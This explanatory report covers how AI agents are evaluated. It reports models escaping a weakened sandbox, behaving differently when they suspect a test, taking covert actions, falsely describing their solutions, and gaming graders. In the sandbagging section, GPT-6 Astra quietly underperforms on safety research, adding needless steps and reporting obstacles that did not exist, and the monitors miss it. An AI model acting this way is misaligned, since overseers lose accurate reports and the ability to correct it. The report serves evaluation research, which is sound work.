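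That allowance has a large effect on an 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of the requests at a company are too vague for anyone to complete, whatever their length. An agent then has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the curve from the invented test, this cuts the 80% horizon from four hours to one, although the agent is as capable as before. Naam has tried to correct for such failures, but the size of the correction is partly guesswork.

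At 50%, the gap is smaller but still large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March, the figures were 23% and 13%. Success rates also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

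Fitting a logistic curve to these figures gives a rough time horizon for real research work. If we treat each range as a single task length near its middle, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the October curve is flatter. Both 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, so they are much weaker evidence than the 50% figures. Still, the calculation suggests why Naam, who looks at 80% success, sees very slow growth, while a reader who looks at 50% would see growth only somewhat slower than on METR's tasks.

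Direct tests of office work suggest a similar level of ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of Epoch AI, who is not connected with the biology trial, gave six models tasks from Epoch's daily work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its index of general ability.

METR accepts much of the objection. It says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that an eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a new hire or freelance contractor who doesn't know the project than to a day's work by an experienced employee. In METR's own studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic grader.

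METR defends the trend. In other fields, it found horizons of very different lengths but similar exponential growth. If that pattern holds, messy work lags behind tidy work by a roughly constant number of doublings. Even a fortyfold gap is only a little over five doublings, or about 19 months at the latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Naam replies that the gap is widening. OpenAI's figures at 50% success give him some support, since they show a slower doubling time of five months, but they cover only seven months at one company, and OpenAI calls its picture partial.

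The objection also matters more for some dangers than for others. Hacking resembles METR's tidy tasks more closely than most office work does, because success in hacking is usually obvious at once. Choosing a new direction for AI research resembles them much less, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

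## Do models behave the same in a test as in use?

Test tasks also differ from ordinary work in that someone set them up to find out what the model would do. Models increasingly recognize when they are in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. This distorts the result if the model then acts differently than it would in use.

Anthropic ran into this problem in November 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model with different safeguards. It had tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off environment), and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with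 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But the 5.2 models also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real settings.

The drop from 21% to 3.1% is too large to be due to chance. If the scenarios are independent, the standard error of the lower figure is only about 0.4 points. It remains unclear whether the model has become less willing to escape in general or only when it suspects a test. Running a hundred times as many scenarios would cut the standard error to 0.04 points but would not distinguish between these two explanations.

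### Why more runs do not help

The expected squared error of a score has two parts:

squared error = bias² + variance of the score

Here, the bias is the gap between the model's average behaviour in the test and in use. Suppose an agent opens files it should not read in 10% of real jobs but in only 2% of test runs, because it usually recognises the test. The bias is 8 points. With 100 runs, the standard error is 1.4 points and the typical total error is 8.1 points. With 10,000 runs, the standard error falls to 0.14 points, but the typical total error is still 8.0 points.

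New tasks don't help if the model recognises them as tests as easily as it did the old ones. Methods for forecasting rare behaviour don't help either, because they extrapolate from what the model did in the test. The evaluator could discard all the runs in which the model recognised the test, but she would need a way to identify them.

### How often models notice

The easiest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to count how often it mentions that it may be in one. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that this model, which Anthropic released in September 2025, did so about 13% of the time. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic also examined Sonnet 4.5's internal activity and found that its representations of fake or suspicious content had grown stronger during training. When researchers suppressed such representations,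 the model mentioned tests less and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested explained only part of its improvement over them.

The same month, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the training cut the rate in one model, o3, from 13% to 0.4%, but greater awareness of being tested may have affected the result. The Decoder describes an experiment that supports this concern, in which covert actions increased when researchers removed signs of this awareness from the model's written reasoning and decreased when they added them.

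Later models show more awareness of being tested. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, as relayed in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo could not properly assess the model's alignment because this awareness was so strong. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic had an investigator review each transcript from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, with tools for reading the model's internal state. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, where 6 or more meant that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, up from 36% for Opus 5.5.

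cheema objects that the system card gives almost no indication of whether awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much. This omission matters. Suppose that 100 audits turned up two cases of misconduct, and that awareness shaped a choice in 43 of them. Without awareness, the number of cases could in principle have been anywhere from zero to 45. The true number is probably far below 45, because most choices are not between good conduct and misconduct, but the 43% figure alone can't narrow the range.

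Models can become more aware of being tested without being trained for it. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two versions of an open model with the same base and training data. One had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and it voiced awareness roughly twice as often. The post cautions that frontier developers train their models quite differently. However, OpenAI has seen a related change in its own models. Reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task itself, which OpenAI calls "metagaming", increased during training meant to improve capabilities.

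### Worse in the test than in use

In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published a study that found models behaved worse in a test than in use, the opposite of the usual fear. They compared six models' results on a safety test called "Respecting warnings" with the models' behaviour in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI's December post *How we measure alignment* confirms the direction of the result, and Infobae reports the figures.

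All six models heeded warnings less often in the test than in use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Their output described the situation as a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. So models can also mistake real work for a test, and may then treat real consequences as imaginary.

Hsu and Arnesen concluded that the model's belief about what the test was measuring mattered most. The model succeeded 46.1% of the time overall, but 61.3% when it correctly inferred that the aim was to respect warnings. It succeeded only 22.8% of the time when it thought the aim was to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. The explanation is plausible because an agent should obey a genuine warning in a file and ignore an attacker's planted instruction, yet the two can look much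 alike.

The figures do not prove it, though. Nobody assigned the guesses at random, so the most suspicious-looking warnings may have caused both the wrong guess and the failure. Hsu and Arnesen also acknowledge that they could match test runs to real cases only approximately, so the real cases may have been easier.

OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for comparing models. Six models are weak evidence for this. The gap between test and production scores also varied so much that two models with the same test score could differ by 27 points in production. An evaluator therefore can't correct a test score by adding a fixed amount.

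Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a more extreme case. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The model still refused to help with a terrorist plot in ordinary conversation, but it complied when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. An obvious test would therefore have overstated how dangerous the model was in conversation, but evaluators who relied on realistic conversations would have missed how it behaved on graded work.

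### One sentence about a benchmark

An evaluator can measure how knowing it is being tested affects a model by telling it about the test in some runs and not in others. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. One of the two prompts began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without this statement and in 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

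peralice calls the result "very tentative". The work took a couple of days and used one environment and one sentence, chosen because it had seemed the most telling change in earlier experiments. Other wordings and tasks might produce much smaller differences.

The experiment measures the effect of telling a model that it is being tested, which may be smaller than the full effect of the model's awareness of a test. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs where it wasn't told, it might take such shortcuts more than 34% of the time in real use. If Fable 5.1 recognised the test in nearly every run anyway, telling it would have added little information, and the small change would not show that it behaves the same way in real use.

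The runs were also hard to judge. On a wider benchmark by peralice's group, Goodhart Labs, Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely that peralice at first took the flagged runs for grader errors. A closer look showed that the model had given false descriptions of its solutions, with numbers that didn't match its code. A grader that relied on the model's account would have counted those runs as honest.

### How the choice of scenarios changes the rate

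The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 benchmarks on 1 December. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits weaknesses in the scoring instead of doing the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, although it also does private evaluations for developers.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, citing TechCrunch, reports how often models bypassed evaluation systems across 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both at 4.1%. Gray Swan's own announcement gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for the best models and lists GPT-6 Astra instead of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the figures may come from different rounds of testing.

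The two Claude models compare very differently on other tests.

| Test | Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart Labs' benchmark of cheating | About 10% | About 30% |
| Gray Swan's reward-hacking scenarios | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Anthropic's weakened sandbox | 3.1% | 3.3% |

On the first test, Fable 5.2 misbehaves a third as often as Opus 5.5, while the other two tests show almost no difference between the models. All three results can be correct. peralice tentatively thinks that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, and that the large improvement is limited to one kind of shortcut.

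Suppose model A never takes obvious shortcuts and model B takes them 40% of the time, while both exploit weak graders 20% of the time. On a test with 20 obvious shortcuts and 5 weak graders, A scores 4% and B scores 36%. On a test with 5 obvious shortcuts and 20 weak graders, A scores 16% and B scores 24%. The gap between the same two models shrinks from 32 points to 8.

Nobody has a list of all the temptations that agents will meet in use, so it isn't clear which mixture of scenarios is right. With only 25 scenarios, one unusual scenario can also have a large effect on the score. A score of 4% could come from a model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24. The choice of scenarios alone would then give a standard error of about 4 points, as large as the score. A single scenario could therefore account for the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%, but not for the difference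 between 4.1% and 62.8%.

### Sandbagging

A model can also perform below its ability on a capability test. Doing so deliberately is called sandbagging, and it could make a dangerous model look harmless. The best-documented recent case of a model holding back without saying so comes from ordinary research work.

In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was making strangely little progress on safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. To investigate, OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. According to results quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed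 about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the other.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both versions. It also describes how Astra's gap changed as OpenAI excluded different runs:

- The gap was 6 points across all runs.
- It was 5 points without the runs in which Astra openly refused.
- It was 4.7 points after OpenAI also excluded runs in which the written reasoning stated an intention to hold back.
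- It was 0.75 points after OpenAI excluded every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt.

These exclusions suggest that the doubts contributed to the gap. They are weaker evidence than the original comparison, because the remaining safety and capability runs may no longer be comparable. But the gap also grew by half when OpenAI told the model to be careful, which supports the same explanation.

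OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious, finding the work questionable but not openly refusing it. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities, trying to influence decisions about its release or strategically obstructing safety research, but it can't rule out motives that didn't appear in the written reasoning.

The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. One of the graders used in that training sometimes scored quiet underperformance above both open refusal and full effort, but OpenAI has not established that this grader caused the behaviour.

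On this evidence, Astra was not sandbagging in the strict sense, but excessive caution could lower a capability score in much the same way. Tests of dangerous capabilities involve work that looks questionable, and a model that does less of it without saying so will score below its true ability. An open refusal is easy to find in the record of a run, but in most of the sessions that first worried OpenAI's researchers, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the company's monitors did not flag the behaviour.

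A model may also reduce its effort for reasons unrelated to danger. HeadTopics' *Claude 5.2の計算回避行動* describes a Goodhart Labs test in which Claude Fable 5.2 had to solve mathematics problems "in its head". In some runs, the tool for entering answers could also serve as a calculator. The model hardly ever used it that way. Yet it stopped within three minutes in 12 of 17 runs with the calculator, compared with 6 of 19 without it. If the calculator made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Goodhart Labs interprets this as saving effort rather than full sandbagging. The calculator still affected the score, because the model worked longer and solved more problems per run without it.

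There is only weak evidence that current models sandbag, or strategically hide dangerous abilities from evaluators. In his commentary on GPT-6.2, thezvi worries about sandbagging because scores on some biological tests fell slightly, but a slight fall can have many causes. The lack of clear cases doesn't prove that sandbagging doesn't happen, because successful sandbagging would look like ordinary failure.

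### Making tests more informative

One remedy is to make the test more like real use. OpenAI replays real conversations with new models and has extended the method to agents. A second language model simulates the responses of the agent's tools, using a snapshot of the code and records of the original session, so the tested agent can take different steps from those in the original session. But OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the simulated responses can reveal that the session is a test, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Evaluators therefore have to keep improving their environments and checking that the results still predict real behaviour.

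That check requires comparing test results with real use, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study. Real use can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model, used the failures to build new tests, and then restored access.

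Records of real use also have gaps. They cover only the work that people gave the model, monitors miss some misconduct, and when a safeguard blocks an action, no one sees what the model would have done next. Waiting for real cases is unacceptable for harms that must not happen even once, which is one reason OpenAI also uses auditing agents to search for failures.

Before release, evaluators can vary the model's awareness that it is being tested, by adding a sentence as peralice did or by suppressing internal signals as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. The developer could then report how the behaviour changed, giving readers the estimate of direction and size that cheema asks for. A large change would show that the original score is a poor guide to real use. A small change is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the test in both conditions, and suppressing one internal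 signal may leave others intact.

Another check is to train the model further. A model can produce the right output for the wrong reason. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite an agent that was rewarded in training for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. To find out whether a language model is similarly aiming for the grader's approval, the researchers train copies of it to hold opposite beliefs about the grader. If the copies then behave differently, their beliefs about the grader are influencing what they do. Similar behaviour is reassuring only if the researchers can show that the training changed those beliefs.

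For hidden abilities, evaluators can use the fine-tuning that Greenblatt and colleagues tested, which works best when they have good demonstrations of the task.

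## Can better-chosen tests cover more at the same cost?

An evaluator who picks tasks at random spends part of her budget on results she could have predicted. If a model has found the flaw in twenty short programs, it will probably find the one in the twenty-first, so she would learn little from that run. Researchers have tried several ways to learn more for the same money. Some choose the most informative tasks from an existing set, and some have a model write new tasks. Others use AI agents to search for failures, or run a few long, realistic tasks instead of many small ones.

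### Choosing the next task

Psychologists developed item response theory to score human exams. In its common two-parameter form, every task has a difficulty, δ, and a discrimination, α, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model with ability θ solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Suppose a model with an ability of 1 attempts two flaw-finding tasks, each with a discrimination of 1. It solves the harder task, with a difficulty of 1, in 50% of runs and the easier one, with a difficulty of −2, in about 95%.

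Fisher information measures how much one run reveals about the model's ability, and here it equals α²p(1 − p). It is 0.25 for the harder, well-matched task and 0.045 for the easier one, so the evaluator would need five or six easy tasks to learn as much as she does from the harder one. Doubling the harder task's discrimination to 2 would quadruple its information. Information from separate runs adds up, and the variance of an unbiased estimate of ability can't be smaller than one divided by the total.

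In an adaptive test, the evaluator uses this formula to pick tasks one at a time. She takes the average ability of earlier models as her first estimate of the new model's ability, runs the most informative task for that level, updates the estimate and chooses again. She usually picks a harder task after a success and an easier one after a failure.

Krumdick and colleagues, who predicted scores on 112 untried tasks from 16 answers, used a version with several abilities. Their method picks the question that should most reduce the uncertainty of the predicted scores. Some questions are far longer than others, and an average question from a puzzle set called "buggy tables" cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as one about world religions. When they divided each question's expected benefit by its average cost, the number of tokens needed to reach an average error of 7 percentage points fell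 from 141,000 to 22,000. Random selection needed almost 400,000. Choosing only the cheapest questions did not work, so the saving depends on how informative the questions are as well as what they cost.

For a fixed number of questions, predictions also tended to improve when the questions came from more tasks. An evaluator limited to 100 questions should therefore spread them across many tasks.

An average error of 7 points is good enough for a rough profile of a new model but not for comparing models with similar scores. If the errors are normally distributed, about one prediction in twenty is off by more than 17 points.

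The token count also leaves out calibration, which took about six million answers from the 55 models that had already attempted every question. That may be worthwhile for exam questions that hundreds of models will answer, but it is much harder to justify for long agent tasks. AISI's study of token budgets covered ten models on 71 short cyber tasks, so each task's difficulty and discrimination would have to be estimated from ten models' results. If none of the ten ever solved a task, the results would show that it is hard but give almost no indication of how hard.

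Microsoft's *ADeLe* may offer a way around this problem. It scores tasks and models on the same abilities, such as reasoning and domain knowledge, and uses those scores to predict how a model will do on tasks it hasn't been tested on. If an evaluator can score a new task by examining what it demands, she doesn't have to wait for dozens of models to attempt it.

Adaptive testing has another drawback when it measures a dangerous ability. A task that the model solves 1% of the time gives about a twenty-fifth as much information about the model's ability as one it solves half the time, so the procedure usually won't select it. But an attack that works once in a hundred attempts may be what the evaluator fears. She then has to run that attack many times, even though this adds little to her estimate of general ability.

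### Covering a benchmark with fewer questions

In *EffiEval*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) choose questions using data from a single model's neurons, so they don't need other models' answers. They run an open model, usually the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on every question in a benchmark and record which neurons contribute most to its answers. An algorithm then builds a subset by repeatedly adding the question that brings in the most new neurons. In theory, the subset covers at least 63% as many neurons as the best possible subset of the same size. The researchers assume that questions which activate different neurons test different abilities.

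EffiEval compares its method with two earlier selections from MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Both tinyBenchmarks and metabench applied item response theory to the results of hundreds or thousands of models, and each reduced MMLU to about 100 questions. The tinyBenchmarks selection missed 11 of the 57 subjects, and metabench's missed 20. EffiEval's selection covered all 57 but needed about 2,080 questions.

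Chance alone could explain much of this. If all the subjects were the same size, 100 random questions would miss about ten of them, and more if the sizes varied. A random sample of 2,080 questions would almost certainly include every subject, because even the smallest has about 100 questions.

Missing some subjects also distorted the rankings less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues ranked 17 models by their scores on each selection and compared that ranking with the one from the full benchmark. Seventeen models make 136 pairs, and the table shows roughly how many were in the wrong order, calculated from the reported rank correlations.

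| Selection from MMLU | Questions | Subjects missed | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | About 10 or more (calculated) | 10 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 11 | 8 |
| metabench | 96 | 20 | 5 |
| Random | 2,082 | Almost certainly none | 2 |
| EffiEval | 2,082 | None | 1 |

EffiEval's own selection of 100 questions put about 7 pairs of models in the wrong order. Metabench missed more subjects than tinyBenchmarks and still gave the best ranking of any small selection. Scores in different subjects are correlated, so a selection can rank models well without covering every subject. But an evaluator who wants to make a claim about one of the 57 subjects, such as virology, needs questions on that subject even if the ranking is just as good without them.

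EffiEval's results also depend on which model supplies the neurons. When the researchers replaced Llama with either of two Qwen models, six to eight pairs came out in the wrong order with the 2,082 questions, compared with two for a random sample. On a test of common sense, they had to replace Llama because its safety restrictions badly hurt its performance. That problem would probably be worse with questions about weapons or hacking.

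### Tasks written by a model

Selecting questions from an existing benchmark, however well, can't test a skill that its designers left out. In a 2025 framework called Active learning for Capability Evaluation (ACE), a strong language model writes the test. This "scientist" model divides a subject into areas, and each area into capabilities such as Bayesian inference or Taylor series. It then writes problems and solutions for each capability, and an automatic check removes those that appear wrong. In mathematics, this produced 433 capabilities and 11,800 tasks, or about 27 tasks per capability.

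ACE's developers checked 180 of its tasks by hand. Only one of the 159 tasks that the automatic check had accepted was faulty, but 14 of the 21 it had rejected were sound. The accepted tasks therefore contain far fewer errors than audits found in SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, though they may also be much easier. If the automatic check rejects sound tasks mainly because the checking model can't solve them, the test loses its hardest tasks. Many tasks for the same capability were also similar, so 27 tasks may provide far fewer than 27 independent observations.

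ACE can then estimate a model's scores on capabilities that nobody has tested. It places each capability on a map by its description, with similar descriptions close together. A statistical method called a Gaussian process predicts the score at each untested point from the scores at nearby points, and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The evaluator next tests the capability that should most reduce the uncertainty across the whole map. The developers report that testing fewer than half of the capabilities brought the estimates to within 0.01 (root-mean-square error) of an exhaustive evaluation. The evidence is limited, because their experiment with OpenAI's o3-mini used only 78 capabilities and set half of them aside to check the predictions.

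These estimates assume that a model does about equally well on skills with similar descriptions. Wu and colleagues' proof about hidden faults shows that some assumption about the model is necessary, and this one is often reasonable. But a model might integrate most functions correctly and make the same mistake with every function of one type. The map would not show that mistake unless the evaluator happened to test the capability it affects.

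The developers also report that ACE covers 94% of the mathematical skills defined on Wikipedia. If Wikipedia's list and the scientist model's list were independent, this would be good evidence of broad coverage. Ecologists similarly reason that if a net catches 94% of previously tagged fish, it has probably caught about 94% of all the fish in the lake.

The two lists are almost certainly not independent. Language models learn from Wikipedia, so the scientist model is more likely to generate the skills that Wikipedia lists. Suppose mathematics has 1,000 skills and Wikipedia lists 500 of them. If ACE covered 470 of those and 100 of the others, it would cover 94% of Wikipedia's list but only 57% of mathematics. The match also does not show whether the tasks for each skill range from easy to hard.

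The 94% figure is still useful evidence that the scientist model left few obvious gaps. But mathematics suits this check because people have catalogued it for centuries. An evaluator who generated cyberattack tasks the same way would have no comparable list to check against.

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune have the scientist model propose open-ended tasks for another model, or for itself, without starting from a fixed subject. An earlier version of the work, *Beyond Benchmarking*, explores whether this could remove human effort from evaluation entirely.

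An open-ended search can find abilities that no human designer would have listed. But it doesn't show how many abilities there are in total, so a thousand discovered abilities could be most of what a model can do or a tiny part of it. A model that generates its own test tasks may also have the same blind spots in writing tasks as in solving them. If it never generates a certain kind of attack, the search won't test that attack, although a user might try it.

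### Agents that search for failures

An auditing agent is a language model that tries to make another model misbehave. It invents a situation, plays the user and often the software tools, and changes its approach if the other model behaves properly. A grader, usually another model, then reads the transcripts. Anthropic has released two open-source tools of this kind. Petri takes a short instruction about what to investigate and explores it in multi-turn conversations. Bloom takes a description of one behaviour, generates many scenarios and measures how often the behaviour appears in them.

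OpenAI's December 2026 post on measuring alignment describes auditing agents as one of three methods, alongside fixed safety tests and monitoring of real use. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a news report on the post, explains that fixed tests cover only known risks and selected environments, while the agents can look for violations that those tests and ordinary use don't reveal. The agents' findings depend on their access and resources, and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use.

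Because an auditor searches for failures, its results don't show how often they occur in ordinary use. Suppose two models both conceal a failed job whenever the user mentions a deadline and a bonus in the same message. Users send the first model such a message once in every thousand messages, and the second only once in every ten million. An auditor that follows hints from one conversation to the next might find the fault in either model within 200 conversations, and the two audit reports could be identical. Over 100 million messages each, however, the first model would conceal 100,000 failures and the second would conceal ten.

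The agent's success rate does not show how often the model misbehaves in real use. If the model misbehaves in 30 of 100 audit conversations, 30% is its rate in conversations that the agent designed to cause misbehaviour. Importance sampling could correct for that design, but only if the evaluator knew how likely each conversation was both in the audit and in real use. She usually knows neither when the agent improvises. The rates from Bloom have the same limitation, because a model invented the scenarios.

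A confirmed find still refutes any claim that the model never behaves that way, and the developer can turn it into a fixed test or search records of real use for similar cases. If the same agent with the same budget finds a fault quickly in one model and can't find it in the next, the developer also has some evidence of improvement. Audits of agents need to be long, however, because a short conversation would miss unwanted actions that happen later. OpenAI points out that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take such actions.

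An audit that finds nothing means little unless the evaluator knows how often the auditing agent finds faults that are present. She can measure this by training known faults into models and checking how often the agent finds them, much as Greenblatt and colleagues tested elicitation on abilities they had hidden themselves. Suppose the agent finds planted faults 80% of the time, and she thinks a new model has a 50% chance of having a fault of the same kind. If the audit finds nothing, that chance falls to about 17%. It should stay higher if natural faults are harder to find than planted ones, or if the model behaves better because it recognises the audit as a test.

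### A few long tasks

An evaluator can also give up breadth and study one or a few realistic tasks closely. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend this as a complement to benchmarks. They would give an agent long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting, and examine the record of its work in detail. People may step in when something unrelated to the ability being tested blocks the agent, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

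In the researchers' first test, an agent had to publish an app in Apple's App Store. Claude Opus 4.6, using the OpenClaw scaffold, wrote a simple breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app, all in about 45 minutes. Apple accepted it ten days later. The researchers had told the agent it was being evaluated, reasoning that success demonstrates a capability whether or not the model knows about the test.

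People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. An automatically graded benchmark might have recorded any of these obstacles as a failure. The record also showed problems that the final result would have hidden. The agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one, and the app had a sound switch that did nothing.

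Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators need large samples only to measure average performance. They say that finding the upper limit of an agent's ability requires seeing its best case, with ample resources and help past incidental obstacles. This argument is sound when the agent succeeds, because one published app proves that the agent can publish one with that much help.

But a best case sets only a lower bound on what the agent can do. An agent that built a simple app might also have managed a much harder one. A failure on a harder app would not locate the agent's limit either. The calculation that gave an upper bound of 26% on the success rate after ten failures gives 63% after three and 95% after one, so an agent that fails a long task once could still succeed at it nearly every time.

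A single run is also likely to miss a success that an agent achieves only rarely. If an agent would succeed in 10% of attempts, the evaluator needs 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing one success. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a single success may be weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go, and they recommend reporting success over many runs, or per dollar spent, where feasible. They also warn against using such tests to rank models, because results can vary more between runs than between agents.

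Evaluators can learn more about a failure from reading the record than from a score of zero. If an agent stops because a window won't open, they can help it past the obstacle and watch the rest. If it misunderstands the task and repeats the mistake after a hint, they have some reason to expect other runs to fail the same way. But this conclusion rests on judgement, and reviewers can miss things. The record of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and the researchers noticed the invented phone number only when they reviewed the record later.

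In the App Store test, an agent developed an app and submitted it to Apple, at a total cost of about $1,000. Developing and submitting the app cost only $25, and the rest was spent checking whether Apple had finished its review. For another $1,000, the researchers could have had the agent build about forty more apps and prepare them for submission, but not submit them, to avoid adding to Apple's queue. This would have given a reasonable estimate of how often the agent gets an app ready to submit. It would not have covered Apple's review, which was easy for the agent in the original test because the reviewers raised no substantive objections.

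For larger projects, the cost of running the model limits how many times a test can be repeated. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form that computers can run. Forty attempts at that price would cost $800,000.

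## What may a developer or a government conclude from the results?

Few developers will pay for forty attempts at a $20,000 experiment before deciding whether to release a model. They act on the evidence they have, judging it against the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

The thresholds describe dangers in the world, not test scores. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. No benchmark score is equivalent to either condition, so somebody has to judge what the scores imply.

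### Warning levels and safety margins

That judgement can be wrong, so a cautious developer acts before a model appears to reach the threshold. It sets a lower score, called the warning level, that triggers precautions. The gap between the warning level and the threshold is the safety margin.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once attackers could use it to complete half of the attacks in some family, and tests for this with forty tasks. Better elicitation after release could add 15 points to the score, an unlucky choice of tasks could make the score 10 points too low, and further training could add 6 points before the next test. If all three happen, a model that scores 19% today could reach 50% before anyone tests it again, so the warning level should be about 19%. Using 400 tasks would raise the warning level only to about 25%, because most of the margin allows for elicitation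 and further training.

With a wide margin, a model that scores 19% and cannot actually do better will get expensive safeguards that also slow down honest users.

Some developers have gone further and taken precautions against a dangerous ability until they had evidence that the model lacked it. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach "High", the level below "Critical". Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out the model giving significant help with biological weapons, and so released it under stronger safeguards.

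### How to argue that a model lacks an ability

One genuine success shows that a model can do something, but a developer who says that it can't needs an argument with several premises. For the flaw-finding test, the claim might be that releasing the model will not help unskilled attackers exploit new memory errors. The argument would run as follows:

1. Unskilled attackers can't find such errors themselves and have no other source of them.
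2. The forty test programs represent the programs that attackers would target.
3. The model's true success rate on such programs is too low to be useful.
4. No attacker will get much more out of the model than the evaluators did.
5. The model tried as hard in the test as it would for an attacker.

The claim about unskilled attackers comes from threat modelling and expert judgement, not from the test. If it is false because attackers can buy flaws cheaply, even a skilled model may add little danger. The developer then needs a different argument for why the release is safe.

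The claims about the programs and the success rate can be wrong because the evaluator tests only a sample. If the model fails on all forty programs, its true success rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tried it on forty other programs could expect about three successes. The 7% bound holds only if the evaluator drew her programs at random from the ones attackers would target, and even then the model could succeed every time on a narrow kind of program.

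The claim about attackers' efforts depends on elicitation, and it can become false after release as tools improve and tokens get cheaper. The claim that the model tried would be false if the model was sandbagging or excessively cautious, and adding more tasks would not fix that. Evaluators can partly check whether the model tried by reading its reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning that helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

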